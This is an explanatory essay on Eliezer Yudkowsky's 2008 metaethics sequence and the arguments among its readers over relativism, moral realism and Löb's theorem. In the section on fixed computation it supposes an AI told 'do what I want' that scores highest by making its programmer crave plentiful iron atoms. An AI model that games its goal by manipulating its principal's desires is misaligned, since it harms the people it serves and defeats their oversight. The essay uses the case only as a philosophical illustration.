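# What did Yudkowsky's metaethics sequence claim? The dispute among its readers

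## What the sequence said, and the terms needed to follow the dispute

The metaethics sequence is a series of blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial-intelligence theorist, published in the summer of 2008. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral words such as "right" and "should" mean and what, if anything, makes a moral statement true. Other branches study which acts are right. Yudkowsky argued that "right" names one particular, very complicated way of judging outcomes. Human brains judge outcomes in roughly this way, but its verdicts would stay the same even if people changed. Readers have argued ever since about whether that makes morality objective or merely human.

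According to the *Metaethics Sequence* index on LessWrong, the discussion site that later took over the posts, the series has 38 posts and ran mainly from 20 June to 22 August 2008. The posts first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, often one a day, with comments open under each. Yudkowsky answered some comments there and others in new posts, so he was still developing the theory while readers argued with it.

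*The Meaning of Right*, the central statement, came on 29 July, after 25 earlier posts in the list. Yudkowsky listed nine of them at the top and warned, "if you start here, I accept no responsibility for any resulting confusion". He also left several hard topics for later posts, including how to work out what people would value if they knew more, so readers who commented that day were judging an unfinished theory. According to LessWrong's entry on metaethics, Yudkowsky came to worry that the series had failed to convey its central point.

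### The argument

Yudkowsky came to the subject through artificial intelligence. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, written after the sequence, he describes the view he held in 1997. He thought of "should" as a kind of pure compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. On that view, the way to find out what is right is to build a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than people, and let it tell us. He argues against this view in much of the sequence.

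The argument starts from the range of possible minds. If a mind is anything that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, then a claim about every mind has two to the power of a trillion chances to be false. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky applies this to persuasion. A mind is a physical system. Suppose a persuasive argument makes a transistor in one such system go to +3 volts, which signals assent. An engineer could build a nearly identical system in which the same transistor goes to −3 volts, and the argument could not prevent this. So for any argument, moral or otherwise, there is a possible mind that it does not persuade. The engineer could still build that system even if one declared that whatever disagrees is "by definition" not a mind, a move that Yudkowsky had mocked the day before in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*.

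The result also covers non-moral arguments. Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A reasoner who follows Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the count of reds and two to the total, gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red. Another reasoner, starting from different assumptions about the barrel, can obey the same laws of probability and arrive at 2/7. Few people conclude from this that there is no fact about what the barrel holds. So the failure of moral arguments to persuade every possible mind doesn't count against morality in particular.

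The result is also more limited than it may look. Many philosophers who believe in objective moral truths can accept the whole argument, because they never supposed that those truths must persuade everybody. The argument shows only that a clever enough machine is not guaranteed to become good by thinking. Counting possible minds does little to establish how often the machines people actually build would be unmoved by moral truths.

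In *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, Yudkowsky explains why rightness feels like a plain property of an act even if it does not consist in persuading everyone. His example is an old pulp magazine cover on which a monster carries off a woman. Fred, the artist, assumes that the monster finds her attractive, because attractiveness seems to him to be a feature of the woman. One correction is that the word has two places to fill, since somebody is attractive *to* somebody. Yudkowsky thinks another correction is equally good, which is that Fred and the monster use the word for two different functions. Fred's is Sexiness_20934, which takes only the woman as its input, and the monster's is Sexiness_72546. The woman scores 5 on Fred's function and 0.01 on the monster's, where a slime mold scores 3. Fred and the monster can agree on all these numbers. The definition of Sexiness_20934 concerns curves, clothing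 and skin texture and does not mention Fred, although it is a fact about Fred that he uses it.

In the sequence, "right" works like Sexiness_20934. Its standard is built in, so the only input is the act or outcome being judged.

In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky argues that the standard should be the one in human heads. He borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a man who thinks that beavers live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers, true or false. Likewise, someone who claims to have no idea what is right, and no idea how to find out, has left the word "right" without a meaning. Yudkowsky also asks what would make something a morality, rather than a stone tablet with an order to murder carved on it, if no human being could perceive it or be argued into it. He concludes that when you use the word "right", you are talking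 about what your brain would recognize as right.

He calls this "a rather large step", and it is. One can accept that people have to begin from their own moral responses, since they have nothing else to begin from, and still deny that those responses settle what the word refers to. People first identified water by its look and taste, but "water" turned out to refer to H2O, a chemical structure they could not see or taste.

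*The Meaning of Right* then describes the mechanism. Suppose a child lies on the railway track in front of a train. Pressing a button will pull a string, which will flip a switch, which will stop the train. If it is right that the child should live, it is right to flip the switch, and so to pull the string and press the button. Value passes backward from the outcome to the actions that cause it. A simple planning machine could do the same by labeling the good outcome "leads-to-child-living" and copying the label back to any action that leads to it. Yudkowsky argues that the human "should" is a label of this kind, but that a much larger procedure assigns it. The procedure checks whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, whether justice was done, and so on through a list that nobody can write down. It also takes in the arguments that would change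 a person's mind about the list. This procedure is the *fixed computation* of the later debates.

In the sequence, moral facts depend partly on the state of the world (did the child live?) and partly on the result of running a computation on it. Claims about that result can be true or false. Suppose that people's brains automatically sorted groups of objects by the remainder left after division by five. A group of 17 would look "2-ish", as would a group of 7. A physicist would find no such label on the objects, but anyone who called the group of 17 "3-ish" would still be wrong.

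It follows that a person can be wrong about what is right. People use the procedure but can't inspect it in their own brains, and they may have false information or may never have heard the argument that would have changed their minds. Yudkowsky wants to be able to say, for example, that our ancestors made an error when they thought they should enslave defeated enemies. In *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* he adds that people sometimes discover a moral truth just by thinking, without any new observation of the outside world, much as they discover the product of two large numbers by multiplying them.

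The last step gives the theory its name. If somebody slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still not be right, he argues, because "right" never meant "whatever I want at the time". He might well kill people, but he would be acting on something other than morality. Replying to a commenter under *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (2008), he gave a test for telling morality from personal preference. If he came to like almonds better than walnuts, it would be right for him to order almond ice cream, so that choice depends on his state of mind and is a personal preference. If he came to want to kill people, it would still not be right for him to do so.

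*Morality as Fixed Computation* illustrates the point with two calculators. Given 2 + 3, one computes the sum. The other computes "what does this calculator output when someone types 2 + 3?", so whatever it displays is automatically correct. Yudkowsky likens people who ask what is right to the first calculator. To show what would go wrong if they were like the second, he imagines an AI with the goal "do what I want". Its score depends on how much of something it delivers and how strongly its programmer desires that thing. If the things the programmer now desires are hard to get, the AI scores highest by making the programmer crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then delivering it. Hardly anyone would call that a good outcome, so people cannot be judging outcomes by whether everyone gets whatever they have come to want.

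### The Pebblesorters and the Babyeaters

Yudkowsky also presented the theory as a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. The Pebblesorters are a species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They cannot say what makes a heap correct, and Yudkowsky does not say either. Some early readers missed that a correct heap is one with a prime number of pebbles, meaning a number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A heap of 7 is therefore correct, while a heap of 8 is not, because 8 is 2 × 4.

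If every Pebblesorter believed a heap of 8 to be correct, all of them would be mistaken, since the eight pebbles would still divide into two rows of four. In the story, the Great Leader Biko proclaims a heap of 91 correct, and his admirers build more of them for generations before the better educated begin to doubt it, since 91 is 7 × 13. Much later, two countries fight a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. It ends when a philosopher puts a heap of 19 next to a heap of 103. Because 19 × 103 = 1957, this works on Pebblesorters as a moral argument. By contrast, a pill that made the whole species long for heaps of 8 would give them a new passion, but 8 would be as divisible as before.

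A human who knows some arithmetic will agree with a Pebblesorter that 7 is "correct", as Pebblesorters use the word, and 8 is not, but will feel no urge to build heaps. To keep the two vocabularies apart, Yudkowsky writes "p-right" and "p-should" for the Pebblesorters' terms. A Pebblesorter p-should scatter a heap of 8. Whether anyone *should* scatter it depends on things like lives and happiness, which scattering it normally doesn't affect. On this account, the two species care about different subjects rather than holding rival opinions about the same one.

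Two groups in the story each get half of this right. The Heap Relativists say that opinion about heaps has merely drifted over time and that nothing makes 91 really incorrect. They also warn that an artificial intelligence might start building heaps of 8. Most Pebblesorters reply that 91 is of course incorrect, and that any superintelligence would immediately see this and build only correct heaps. On the sequence's view, the relativists are wrong about 91 but right about the AI, which could know that 8 is not prime and still build heaps of 8.

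Yudkowsky's parable simplifies the human case by giving all Pebblesorters the same standard, which can be stated in one line. Nobody has a one-line statement of the human standard, and whether all humans share a standard is an empirical question.

The Babyeaters, an alien species in Yudkowsky's fiction, prize eating their own young. Yudkowsky's theory treats them the same way as the Pebblesorters. They are very good at following their own standard, but that standard is not what the word "right" refers to. This is harder to accept for the Babyeaters than for the Pebblesorters, because eating one's young looks like part of a moral code, and a monstrous one, so the Babyeaters and humans seem to disagree about what is right.

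### The labels

Philosophers have a stock of labels for theories of this kind, and readers of the sequence tried most of them on it.

*Cognitivism* is the view that moral statements are true or false. A cognitivist thinks "stealing is wrong" is true or false just as "the shop is closed" is, unlike a cheer at a football match, which is neither. The sequence is plainly cognitivist. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral statements are true and, on many definitions, that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. A realist in this stricter sense thinks cruelty is wrong whatever anyone feels about it, just as a bridge that can bear only ten tons will give way under twenty whatever the driver hopes.

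*Relativism* is the view that the truth of a moral statement varies with the person, culture or species from whose standpoint one judges it. Similarly, in January "It is winter" is true in Oslo but false in Sydney. *Subjectivism* is the view that the attitudes of one or more minds make moral statements true, much as a song is popular only because people like it.

People often confuse relativism with subjectivism, and the difference matters for this theory. Suppose that "right" meant "what human beings approved of in 2008". Human attitudes would then make moral statements true, which is subjectivism. But the truth would not vary from one judge to another, because a Pebblesorter who used the word in that sense would have to consult the same human attitudes as everyone else. Someone could therefore show that the theory isn't relativist without showing that it isn't subjectivist.

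The remaining terms come from the philosophy of language. *Sense* is the way an expression picks something out, and *reference* is the thing it picks out. "My dentist" and "the woman who lives upstairs" may differ in sense but refer to the same person, and someone can know her under both descriptions without realizing that they describe one person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* defines a *rigid designator* as a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists, and never to anything else. The usual example is "water". People first used the word for the clear liquid in lakes and rivers, which turned out to be H2O. In an imagined world, the lakes hold a different clear liquid, which philosophers call XYZ. If "water" is rigid, those lakes contain no water. "The liquid in the lakes" is not rigid, because it refers to H2O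 in our world and XYZ in the other. Yudkowsky discusses the same case in programming terms in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*. One can treat "water" as a rule that takes in a world and returns a substance, or as the substance that the rule returned when applied to our world.

The example suggests a similar reading of the pill. The word "right" may have come to refer to a certain computation because of what human minds are like, much as "water" came to refer to H2O because H2O filled the lakes and rivers. The word may then keep that referent even in imagined worlds where human minds are different. The philosopher Richard Chappell restated the sequence in roughly these terms in 2011.

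### What the text leaves open

Three things in the posts admit of more than one reading, and a good deal of the later quarrel depends on them.

One question is whose computation Yudkowsky means, because his pronouns change during *The Meaning of Right*. At one point the computation is his own: "only upon me is it written". Near the end he tells the reader that it is also what "labels things right in your own brain". In between he writes more carefully about human beings in general, saying that among neurologically intact people there is "much cause to hope for overlap and coherence". That is a prediction about how far people agree, not part of the definition of "right".

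If each speaker's "right" refers to that speaker's own computation, two people arguing about abortion may be talking about different things. If it refers to a computation that humanity shares, they are talking about the same thing, but someone whose own standard differs from the shared one could reason without error and still be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines three people who find a pie, one of them a psychopath who demands all of it. He says that a fair division is a third each, and that fairness is not "what everyone thinks is fair". He does not say whether the psychopath has misjudged a standard that all three share or has a different standard.

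It is also not settled how far one has to idealize the computation. It could mean a person's present values, or the values that person would reach after hearing every relevant argument. Yudkowsky regards his present values as an approximation to the latter, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, however, he rejects the proposal that "I should do X" means "I would attempt X if I were fully informed", and says that "should" stands for one unchanging question, "or perhaps a fixed framework". In the comments he separates a starting state, which includes a person's dispositions to change under argument, from the *extrapolated* values that could be worked out from it. He also concedes there that hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead the same person to different final values. There would then be several candidates for the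 moral standard, and no basis outside the starting state for choosing among them. Pills can change people too, so somebody has to decide which changes count. Yudkowsky replies that this decision is itself a moral judgement, which one makes with the values one already has. He admits that this is circular and thinks that no account of morality can avoid it.

The word "objective" causes the most trouble. Yudkowsky calls moral judgements "subjunctively objective", like mathematics, meaning that they stay the same when we imagine people thinking otherwise. He also calls them "subjectively objective", like probability, meaning that the person making the judgement experiences morality as fixed, even after learning that their own brain computes it. Under *Inseparably Right* he wrote, "My metaethics is real and objective, just not universal." A commenter answered with a dictionary-style definition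 on which a moral judgement is objective if its truth does not depend on the beliefs or feelings of any person or group. Yudkowsky replied that his theory met this definition, because whether the child is off the train tracks does not depend on what anyone believes or feels. He is right about the child, but the word "good" applies to the child's rescue, and not to a heap of seven pebbles, because of the kind of creature that uses the word. The definition leaves open whether that kind of dependence counts.

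## The first readers in 2008, and Yudkowsky's explanation of why they did not follow

Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for Overcoming Bias alongside Yudkowsky, was among the first to comment on *The Meaning of Right*. He asked for a summary and pointed out an ambiguity. Yudkowsky had included in morality the arguments that would sway people if they heard them, and Hanson asked whether he meant sway them to act or only to agree that an act is moral. The first reading makes morality just what people would want after thinking everything through, while the second still requires an explanation of what they are agreeing to.

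Yudkowsky replied that he preferred to write first and summarize afterwards, since otherwise he was never sure what there was to summarize. He added that English needs a separate word for the part of our values that concerns other people and that we expect others to share. He said this part does not always outweigh the rest of our values. Two years later, one reader wrote that this short comment had cleared up their remaining confusion about the theory.

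### Whose standard?

Most of the early objections were to the claim that "right" has its standard built in. The commenter Andy Wood valued happiness and human life, as Yudkowsky did, but asked how people who define "right" by other values are wrong "in any sense beyond their disagreement with my values". Nick Tarleton pointed out that when another person says "right", the word refers to that person's function, which may or may not match Yudkowsky's, though he added that this didn't bother him.

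Another commenter wrote out a rival function, "God's_big_computation", which awards points for submission, worship and the conquest of heathens. The commenter thought it was closer than Yudkowsky's list to what most people on Earth believed. The objection was that Yudkowsky had only replaced the question of which acts are right with the equally hard question of which computation to use.

While commenters were still discussing the post, Yudkowsky added a passage to it on whether morality is universal. He conceded that it is not universal beyond human beings, writing "sorry, that one I really can't give back". The post as it now stands therefore includes a reply to its first commenters.

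The addition did not satisfy a commenter named Allan, probably the Allan Crossman who commented under later posts. Allan called Yudkowsky's standard Morality_8472 and accepted that whether an act satisfies it is an objective fact, but asked why anyone should choose it over Morality_11283. In Allan's view, it didn't help that Morality_8472 is right by its own standard. Allan concluded that Yudkowsky had produced "another type of anti-realist relativism".

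Allan had asked why we *should* choose one morality over the other. Yudkowsky replied that if this "should" expresses a moral standard, Allan already has one. If it doesn't, Yudkowsky asked what it meant and how anyone could choose between moralities without already having one.

It's a good reply, because nobody can choose a morality without using some standard. But a Pebblesorter could use it just as well against a skeptical Pebblesorter. A later commenter in the thread answered that "should" here can mean "is rationally preferable", judged by norms of reasoning that are neutral between moralities. That would escape Yudkowsky's dilemma if such norms favored one morality over the rest, but the commenter did not try to show that they do.

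Allan also denied that an objective morality would have to persuade everyone, since for any objective fact there is presumably some possible mind that nobody could convince of it. Here he used Yudkowsky's own argument about possible minds against him. Yudkowsky had asked in what further sense a morality could be objective if it left a paperclip maximizer (an imagined AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible) unmoved. By Allan's reasoning, the AI's indifference doesn't show that morality isn't objective. But Allan said only that an objective foundation might exist, not what it might be.

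At least one reader thought the theory claimed too much authority, while the others thought it claimed too little. This reader argued that if somebody carved the correct output for every situation on an enormous stone tablet, then on Yudkowsky's account people ought to obey the tablet whenever it contradicted their own judgement. The reader concluded that Yudkowsky had rediscovered morality as the will of God and merely replaced God with a stone, and feared that self-described rationalists would treat their own moral sense as a direct line to the tablet. Another commenter replied that the tablet's contents would come from Yudkowsky's own brain, which makes it very unlike a divine command.

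Eleven days later the argument resumed in the comments on *Inseparably Right*. Roko said that Yudkowsky had defined about six billion rightnesses, one for each person, and asked whose would go into the AI. Yudkowsky described his metaethics to Roko as "real and objective, just not universal". He explained that fixed computations are objective, "and at least halfway real". By "objective" he meant that the computation has a definite result whoever runs it, not that every mind has a reason to run it.

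Roko still objected that Yudkowsky had taken his own beliefs and feelings, turned them into an object and then claimed that it was objective, and that he would have done the same with different feelings. Roko also wondered how two people could have a sensible conversation if one of them insisted on using "morality" to mean "morality_Eliezer2008". The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting as Richard, took up that point and argued that, under an adequate theory, people who argue about abortion must be able to actually contradict each other.

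Manon de Gaillande made the most personal objection in the thread. De Gaillande did not care about some things most people care about, tried to act as if they mattered, and had hoped for an argument that would make the caring sincere. De Gaillande objected that Yudkowsky had instead offered something that would work for any set of goals. One could tell a paperclip maximizer that "good" means "maximizes paperclips", and ask it whether a little philosophical doubt was worth giving up the beauty of a universe full of paperclips.

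Under Yudkowsky's theory, that speech opens with a falsehood, because "good" does not mean "maximizes paperclips". But the speaker could replace "good" with the machine's own word and leave the rest unchanged, and the machine would then have no less reason to be reassured than a human reader of the original. De Gaillande was right that the post gives people who lack the usual values no reason to acquire them, though Yudkowsky had never promised one.

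### Löb's theorem

By 19 August Yudkowsky had decided that his explanations were failing. In *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, published that day, he said he had tried calling morality a "computation", and then an "abstracted idealized dynamic", and that neither had worked. Readers still could not see how, on his theory, doing what is right differed from doing what is human or doing as one pleases. He attributed this to *inferential distance*, the number of steps of explanation between what a writer takes for granted and what a reader already accepts. He suspected that practicing mathematical logic had taught him to make such distinctions, and that many of his readers had not had that practice.

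His example was a theorem of the logician Martin Löb about Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode proofs as numbers, so PA can express the statement "P is provable in PA", written □P. This is a different statement from P. If P is "7 is prime", then □P is the statement that there is a proof in PA that 7 is prime.

To trust PA is to hold that whatever it proves is true, or in other words that □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") for every statement P. One might expect PA to be able to prove this about itself. Löb's theorem says that it can do so only for statements that it proves anyway. With ⊢ for "proves", the theorem reads:

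If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

The same holds for stronger systems of the usual kind, with □ then standing for provability in the stronger system.

Now let P be the statement 0 = 1. A consistent system does not prove 0 = 1, so by the theorem it does not prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" either. But to prove its own soundness, a system would have to prove that statement, along with the corresponding statement for every other P. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own soundness. If a system of this kind does prove it, the system also proves every other statement, including 0 = 1.

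*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, which Yudkowsky drew with a collaborator named Marcello and published shortly before, lays out the proof in ten steps. It turns on a sentence L that logicians can construct so as to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that PA proves □P → P. The reasoning, slightly condensed, then goes as follows:

1. If L is provable, so is the equivalent statement □L → P.
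2. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable.
3. From these two together, if L is provable, P is provable.
4. By the supposition, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
5. But that is just what L states. PA has therefore proved L, and it can also prove that L is provable.
6. By step 4, PA proves P.

The theorem is easy to misstate, because it requires PA to *prove* □P → P and not just that □P → P be true. Yudkowsky set his readers a puzzle in which the theorem is carelessly written as (□P → P) → P. Ordinary logic converts this into "if P is not provable, then P", so 2 = 1 follows from the lack of a proof that 2 = 1. Commenters traced the mistake to confusing assuming a statement with having proved it. One of them, whom Yudkowsky addressed as Sasha, supplied the correct form, □(□P → P) → □P. So at least some of the blog's readers could distinguish a statement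 from its proof when the subject was arithmetic.

### From arithmetic to morality

Yudkowsky compared three systems. One was Peano arithmetic (PA), in which a proof from the axioms establishes a statement, but a proof that such a proof exists does not by itself establish it.

PA+1 is PA plus the principle that whatever PA proves is true. Adding this principle is harmless as long as PA is sound, and useful because PA+1 can prove some truths about numbers that PA cannot. The principle covers what PA proves, not what PA+1 proves.

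Self-PA is PA plus the principle that whatever *Self-PA* proves is true. It looks almost the same as PA+1, but by Löb's theorem it proves every statement.

The calculators from *Morality as Fixed Computation* fit the same pattern. PA resembles the calculator that adds 2 and 3, while Self-PA resembles the one that computes what it will itself display, so that any answer it gives is correct. For PA+1, Yudkowsky introduced another machine, which computes what the adding calculator would display, perhaps by tracing its transistors. This machine also gets 5, but it doesn't make the adding calculator's answers correct by definition.

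In the moral case, someone who flips the switch because a child will otherwise die is *using* a standard, and resembles PA. Their reason is about a child and a train, not about their own brain or humanity.

The same person might later reflect on the standard, describe it in general terms (lives, happiness, people's control over their own affairs) and endorse it. That resembles PA+1, and Yudkowsky sees nothing wrong with it.

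But suppose the person says that flipping the switch is right *because* people judge it to be right. The person is now justifying the act by the fact that people have a certain standard. The same reasoning would justify anything people came to judge right, including killing. Yudkowsky complained that readers kept thinking he meant this. When they summed up his view as "right is whatever humans value", they were describing Self-PA, or the calculator that cannot be wrong.

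The analogy illustrates the distinction well, but it proves nothing about ethics. Self-PA is committed to every statement of arithmetic, whereas a person who says "I trust my moral judgement" is not committed to every moral claim. Yudkowsky allowed that Löb's theorem might not apply directly, since people, unlike formal systems, cannot help asking why they should trust the framework they use. A commenter on the 2012 rerun of *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, part of a project to reread the old posts one at a time, pointed out another limit. Somebody outside PA can believe without trouble that PA proves only truths, but PA has nothing to offer about ethics, where one would need a way to show that a moral statement is false.

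People have some grounds for trusting PA, since nobody has ever found a false statement about numbers that it proves. Yudkowsky's critics asked what could similarly check the human moral standard, apart from that standard itself.

### No license to be human

The sequel, *No License To Be Human*, came the next day. It was meant to shorten the inferential distance but lengthened it, at least for readers who didn't know the mathematical logic it used. Even some willing readers found it hard to follow. Under the 2012 rerun, one asked what the post was supposed to mean. Another explained that a license is a credential that gives someone the right to do something, and that Yudkowsky was denying that "the human thing to do" is such a credential. "Unfortunately," this person added, "his analogy is with some complicated mathematical logic."

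Yudkowsky begins with beliefs about facts. If five people explore a city and each draw an accurate street map, the maps should roughly agree, because there is only one city. But someone who stays at home with the blinds down can invent a map and copy it four times, and those five maps will agree perfectly, so agreement alone doesn't show that maps are accurate.

The same goes for a mind that examines its own methods and approves of them. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who reason backwards from experience, so that each time a coin lands heads they become more confident that it will land tails. If someone objects that this method has always failed, the creatures can reply that this is why they expect it to work now. Their outlook is coherent but hopeless. Yudkowsky thinks reflection helps human beings because they started with a roughly sound instinct for learning from experience. They have to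 use that instinct to judge that it is sound. He accepts that this is circular, but denies that all circular reasoning of this kind is equally good.

He then applies this to morality. The Pebblesorters might one day discover the test for prime numbers, recognize it as what they had always cared about, and endorse it wholeheartedly. Their way of deciding would then be coherent, but that would not make it right, because it would still be about prime numbers.

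Some readers suggested that if the Pebblesorters have "p-right", Yudkowsky should call the human standard "h-right". He refused because the prefix implies that being human is what makes the standard correct. In his view, the reason to save a life is the life itself. He considers humans fortunate to have started out caring about such things, and he knows that he is using human values to make that judgment.

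The comparison between the two halves of the post is looser than it first appears, and Yudkowsky himself called it inexact. The creatures who reason backwards will keep losing bets on coins, so an observer has some way to tell that they are wrong. But the Pebblesorters need not mispredict anything. They could know every fact that humans know, including all the facts about human morality, and go on sorting pebbles.

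### Did the readers confuse the levels?

Yudkowsky's diagnosis fits some of the commenters, but not those with the strongest objections.

Yudkowsky's explanation fits a commenter under *The Meaning of Right* who took him to be saying that whatever our conscience tells us is right, because its output is what "right" means. The commenter objected that people can retrain their conscience over time, so morality is subjective in the long run. But Yudkowsky had meant to rule out that reading with his example of a pill that makes him want to kill. Another commenter suspected that "morality as preference" had merely become "morality as aggregate preference", but doubted that Yudkowsky had meant this.

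One reply to the Löb post is harder to classify. Its writer liked the mathematics but saw no added support for claims such as "I favor the human one because it is h-right". Yudkowsky had not given that justification. Earlier in August he had written that he sided with humans against Pebblesorters because the human perspective was right, not because it was human. But the commenter also advised him to present human values as a preference and be an "out-of-the-closet-relativist", and that advice does not depend on the mistake.

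A commenter called IL raised an objection that was explicitly not about levels. IL accepted that a person's values affect which moral arguments will change those values, but doubted that the person would end up with the same values whichever arguments they heard first, and asked for evidence. Yudkowsky answered, without appealing to Löb's theorem, that he had never said that extrapolating human morality gives a single outcome. He warned readers not to attribute ideas to him merely because other people attacked him for holding them. Another reader who had thought he was predicting agreement thanked him, said this explained a lot, and now mostly agreed with him.

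Weeks before the Löb post, a commenter named Marcello had raised a similar worry under *The Meaning of Right*. He asked why we should expect human values to cohere at all, when they are "god-shatter, not Peano Arithmetic". "Godshatter" is Yudkowsky's word for the jumble of desires that evolution left in people. The commenter may be the same Marcello who helped to draw the cartoon proof and, if so, he knew the theorem well.

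The charge of relativism is the most important case. In the comments on *No License To Be Human*, Larry D'Anna asked whether everyone who rejects universally compelling arguments counts as a relativist. A commenter who agreed with Yudkowsky on most of the substance answered, "Yeah, pretty much." The commenter fairly described Yudkowsky's theory as saying that he has a code he can state roughly, and that any sufficiently good reasoner, of any species, could in principle work out whether an act complies with it. But the commenter added that most people use "moral code" to mean a system of rules that moves an agent to act, so they would say that the Pebblesorters have one. An absolutist believes that one code binds everybody. If no code does, and different codes move different agents, then morality is relative to the agent.

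This argument does not rely on the claim that an act is right because humans approve of it. The commenter and Yudkowsky disagree about the word "morality". Yudkowsky uses it as the name of one particular standard, while the commenter uses it for a role that different standards can fill for different creatures, much as "currency" covers both the dollar and the yen.

The Löb analogy does not settle the choice between these uses, because it applies to the Pebblesorters too. When they see 91 pebbles laid out in 7 rows of 13, they scatter the heap because it divides evenly, not because Pebblesorters disapprove of such heaps. Like humans, they use their standard without citing it. A reader can therefore learn to distinguish using a standard from citing it and still ask, as Allan did, why this morality and not another.

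Caledonian, a persistent critic, was blunter. Under *No License To Be Human*, Caledonian accused Yudkowsky of building castles in the clouds and resting the foundation on the roof, and asked why anyone should care about a code that Yudkowsky had "arbitrarily chosen to call right". Yudkowsky had already announced under *The Meaning of Right* that he would delete the parts of Caledonian's comments that had no content.

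Caledonian may have meant that, on this theory, Yudkowsky's choice makes the code right, which is the confusion Yudkowsky had described. But Caledonian was not confused if the point was that people who don't already share the code have no reason to follow it. The commenter who had called the theory relativist conceded that point, saying that people should care about their own code, which will overlap with Yudkowsky's because they are human too, and that nothing one could say would make a Pebblesorter care about his. Yudkowsky would at least object to the word "chosen", since he had written that he would not change his morality even if he could.

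Some critics later rejected Yudkowsky's explanation of why they had not followed him. One recalled that he and others had objected in 2008 to Yudkowsky's insistence that he was not a relativist, and that Yudkowsky had mistaken this for an attack on the theory itself. The writer of a later comment agreed that "right", as Yudkowsky used it, was a rigid designator, and that changing human beings would not change what is right, but still wanted to know why the word should name this computation rather than any other.

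## The 2010 thread on whether the theory is relativism

The complaint that Yudkowsky was a relativist who refused the name resurfaced indirectly in 2010. Commenting on a LessWrong post by another user, Wei Dai, about the complexity of human values, the philosopher Toby Ord noted that many posts on the site combined a belief in complicated values with a disbelief in moral realism. He granted that the two fit well together. If value depends on what humans are like, it can be as complicated as they are, and Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, doesn't count against it. But realism fits equally well with the belief that value is simple, and many posters gave that combination almost no chance of being true. Ord thought this was overconfident for people who weren't experts. He cited the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, in which 56.3% accepted or leaned toward moral realism and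 27.7% toward anti-realism.

Roko, who had argued with Yudkowsky two years earlier, replied with a post titled *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. He suspected that most of the realists in the survey believed something quite mild. He contrasted this with what he called *strong moral realism*, a view he had once given some credence. On this view, all or almost all beings, whether human, alien or AI, would agree on what state the universe ought to be in if they had enough computing power and an accurate picture of the world. They would therefore help one another bring that state about.

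Ord objected that this had become a guess about the biology or sociology of aliens rather than philosophy. He said a very clever being might refuse to believe any philosophical or mathematical claim, and the claim could still be true. Roko answered that a philosophical claim wasn't worth much if intelligent beings across the universe would not largely agree on it.

Yudkowsky's realism fails that test, as Roko pointed out. He described Yudkowsky as scoring any arrangement of matter against a long list of criteria for goodness, which settles even contested questions such as abortion. Someone who holds this view doesn't prefer shorter lists, doesn't expect aliens to have found the same list, and doesn't update the list on evidence, since they want it to stay the same. They also know that an alien with a different list won't change it on hearing that their own list is "true goodness", or on learning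 how they came by it. An anti-realist behaves the same way. Roko concluded that "realist" had become a "Grand Badge Of Authority" that people pin to their morals after every testable meaning of the word has failed.

The point about evidence is the weak one, because on Yudkowsky's account people can't fully inspect their own standard. They can be wrong about what is on the list and can learn better. Roko partly allowed for this by describing the list as what a human mind would settle on after learning all the relevant facts. Someone who thinks moral statements only express approval or disapproval has no such list to be wrong about. But Roko was right that none of this makes any difference to the aliens.

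### Komponisto's charge

Yudkowsky replied that he preferred to call himself a cognitivist. He believed that moral statements have a truth value, which is one sense of "realism". He did not accept another sense, in which morality is "transcendent ineffable stuff" that compels every agent to obey and could make murder right by changing its state.

He also answered the argument from Occam's razor. As far as he knew, only physical events, logical implications, or mixtures of the two make a statement true. People have good reason to prefer simple hypotheses about what causes events, but no such reason to prefer simple axioms, except that short ones are prettier. So if nobody favors a short list of values over a long one, this may only mean that moral facts are logical facts.

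The commenter komponisto agreed that there is no ineffable stuff. But he thought that most people would take talk of moral facts to be about exactly that, and that the public already called the view he and Yudkowsky shared "moral relativism". He recalled objecting in 2008 to Yudkowsky's denial of that label, not to the theory. He argued that the theory is relativist because "it refers explicitly to particular agents", namely humans. That leaves it open to a charge of chauvinism, since someone can ask why we should do what we prefer when the Babyeaters prefer something else. Komponisto thought the correct answer was "because that's what we prefer", but he could see why people disliked it, since one human culture could give the same answer while overriding another's preferences.

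Yudkowsky denied that ordinary people believe in ineffable stuff. He said they believe it is wrong to sneak into Jane's tent while she is out and steal her water-gourd, and that it takes a lot of bad philosophy to get from there to anything transcendent. He wrote of komponisto's definition, "I agree that this constitutes relativism, and deny that I am a relativist." He said the correct answer to the question about chauvinism is that children shouldn't die, and should live and be happy and have fun, an answer that doesn't mention human beings.

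Komponisto and Yudkowsky had agreed on a form of words but applied it to different things. Komponisto said that the *theory* refers to humans, and Yudkowsky replied that the *reason* for saving a child does not. Both claims are true. Yudkowsky had to discuss human brains in *The Meaning of Right* to explain what "right" refers to, but someone pulling a child off a railway track doesn't need to think about brains.

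### What causes the caring, and what justifies the act

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky, saying that he defines morality in terms of an objective computation that humans happen to carry out, not in terms of humans themselves. The reply was that this can hardly be a coincidence, since Yudkowsky has a human brain and surely refers to that computation because human brains carry it out.

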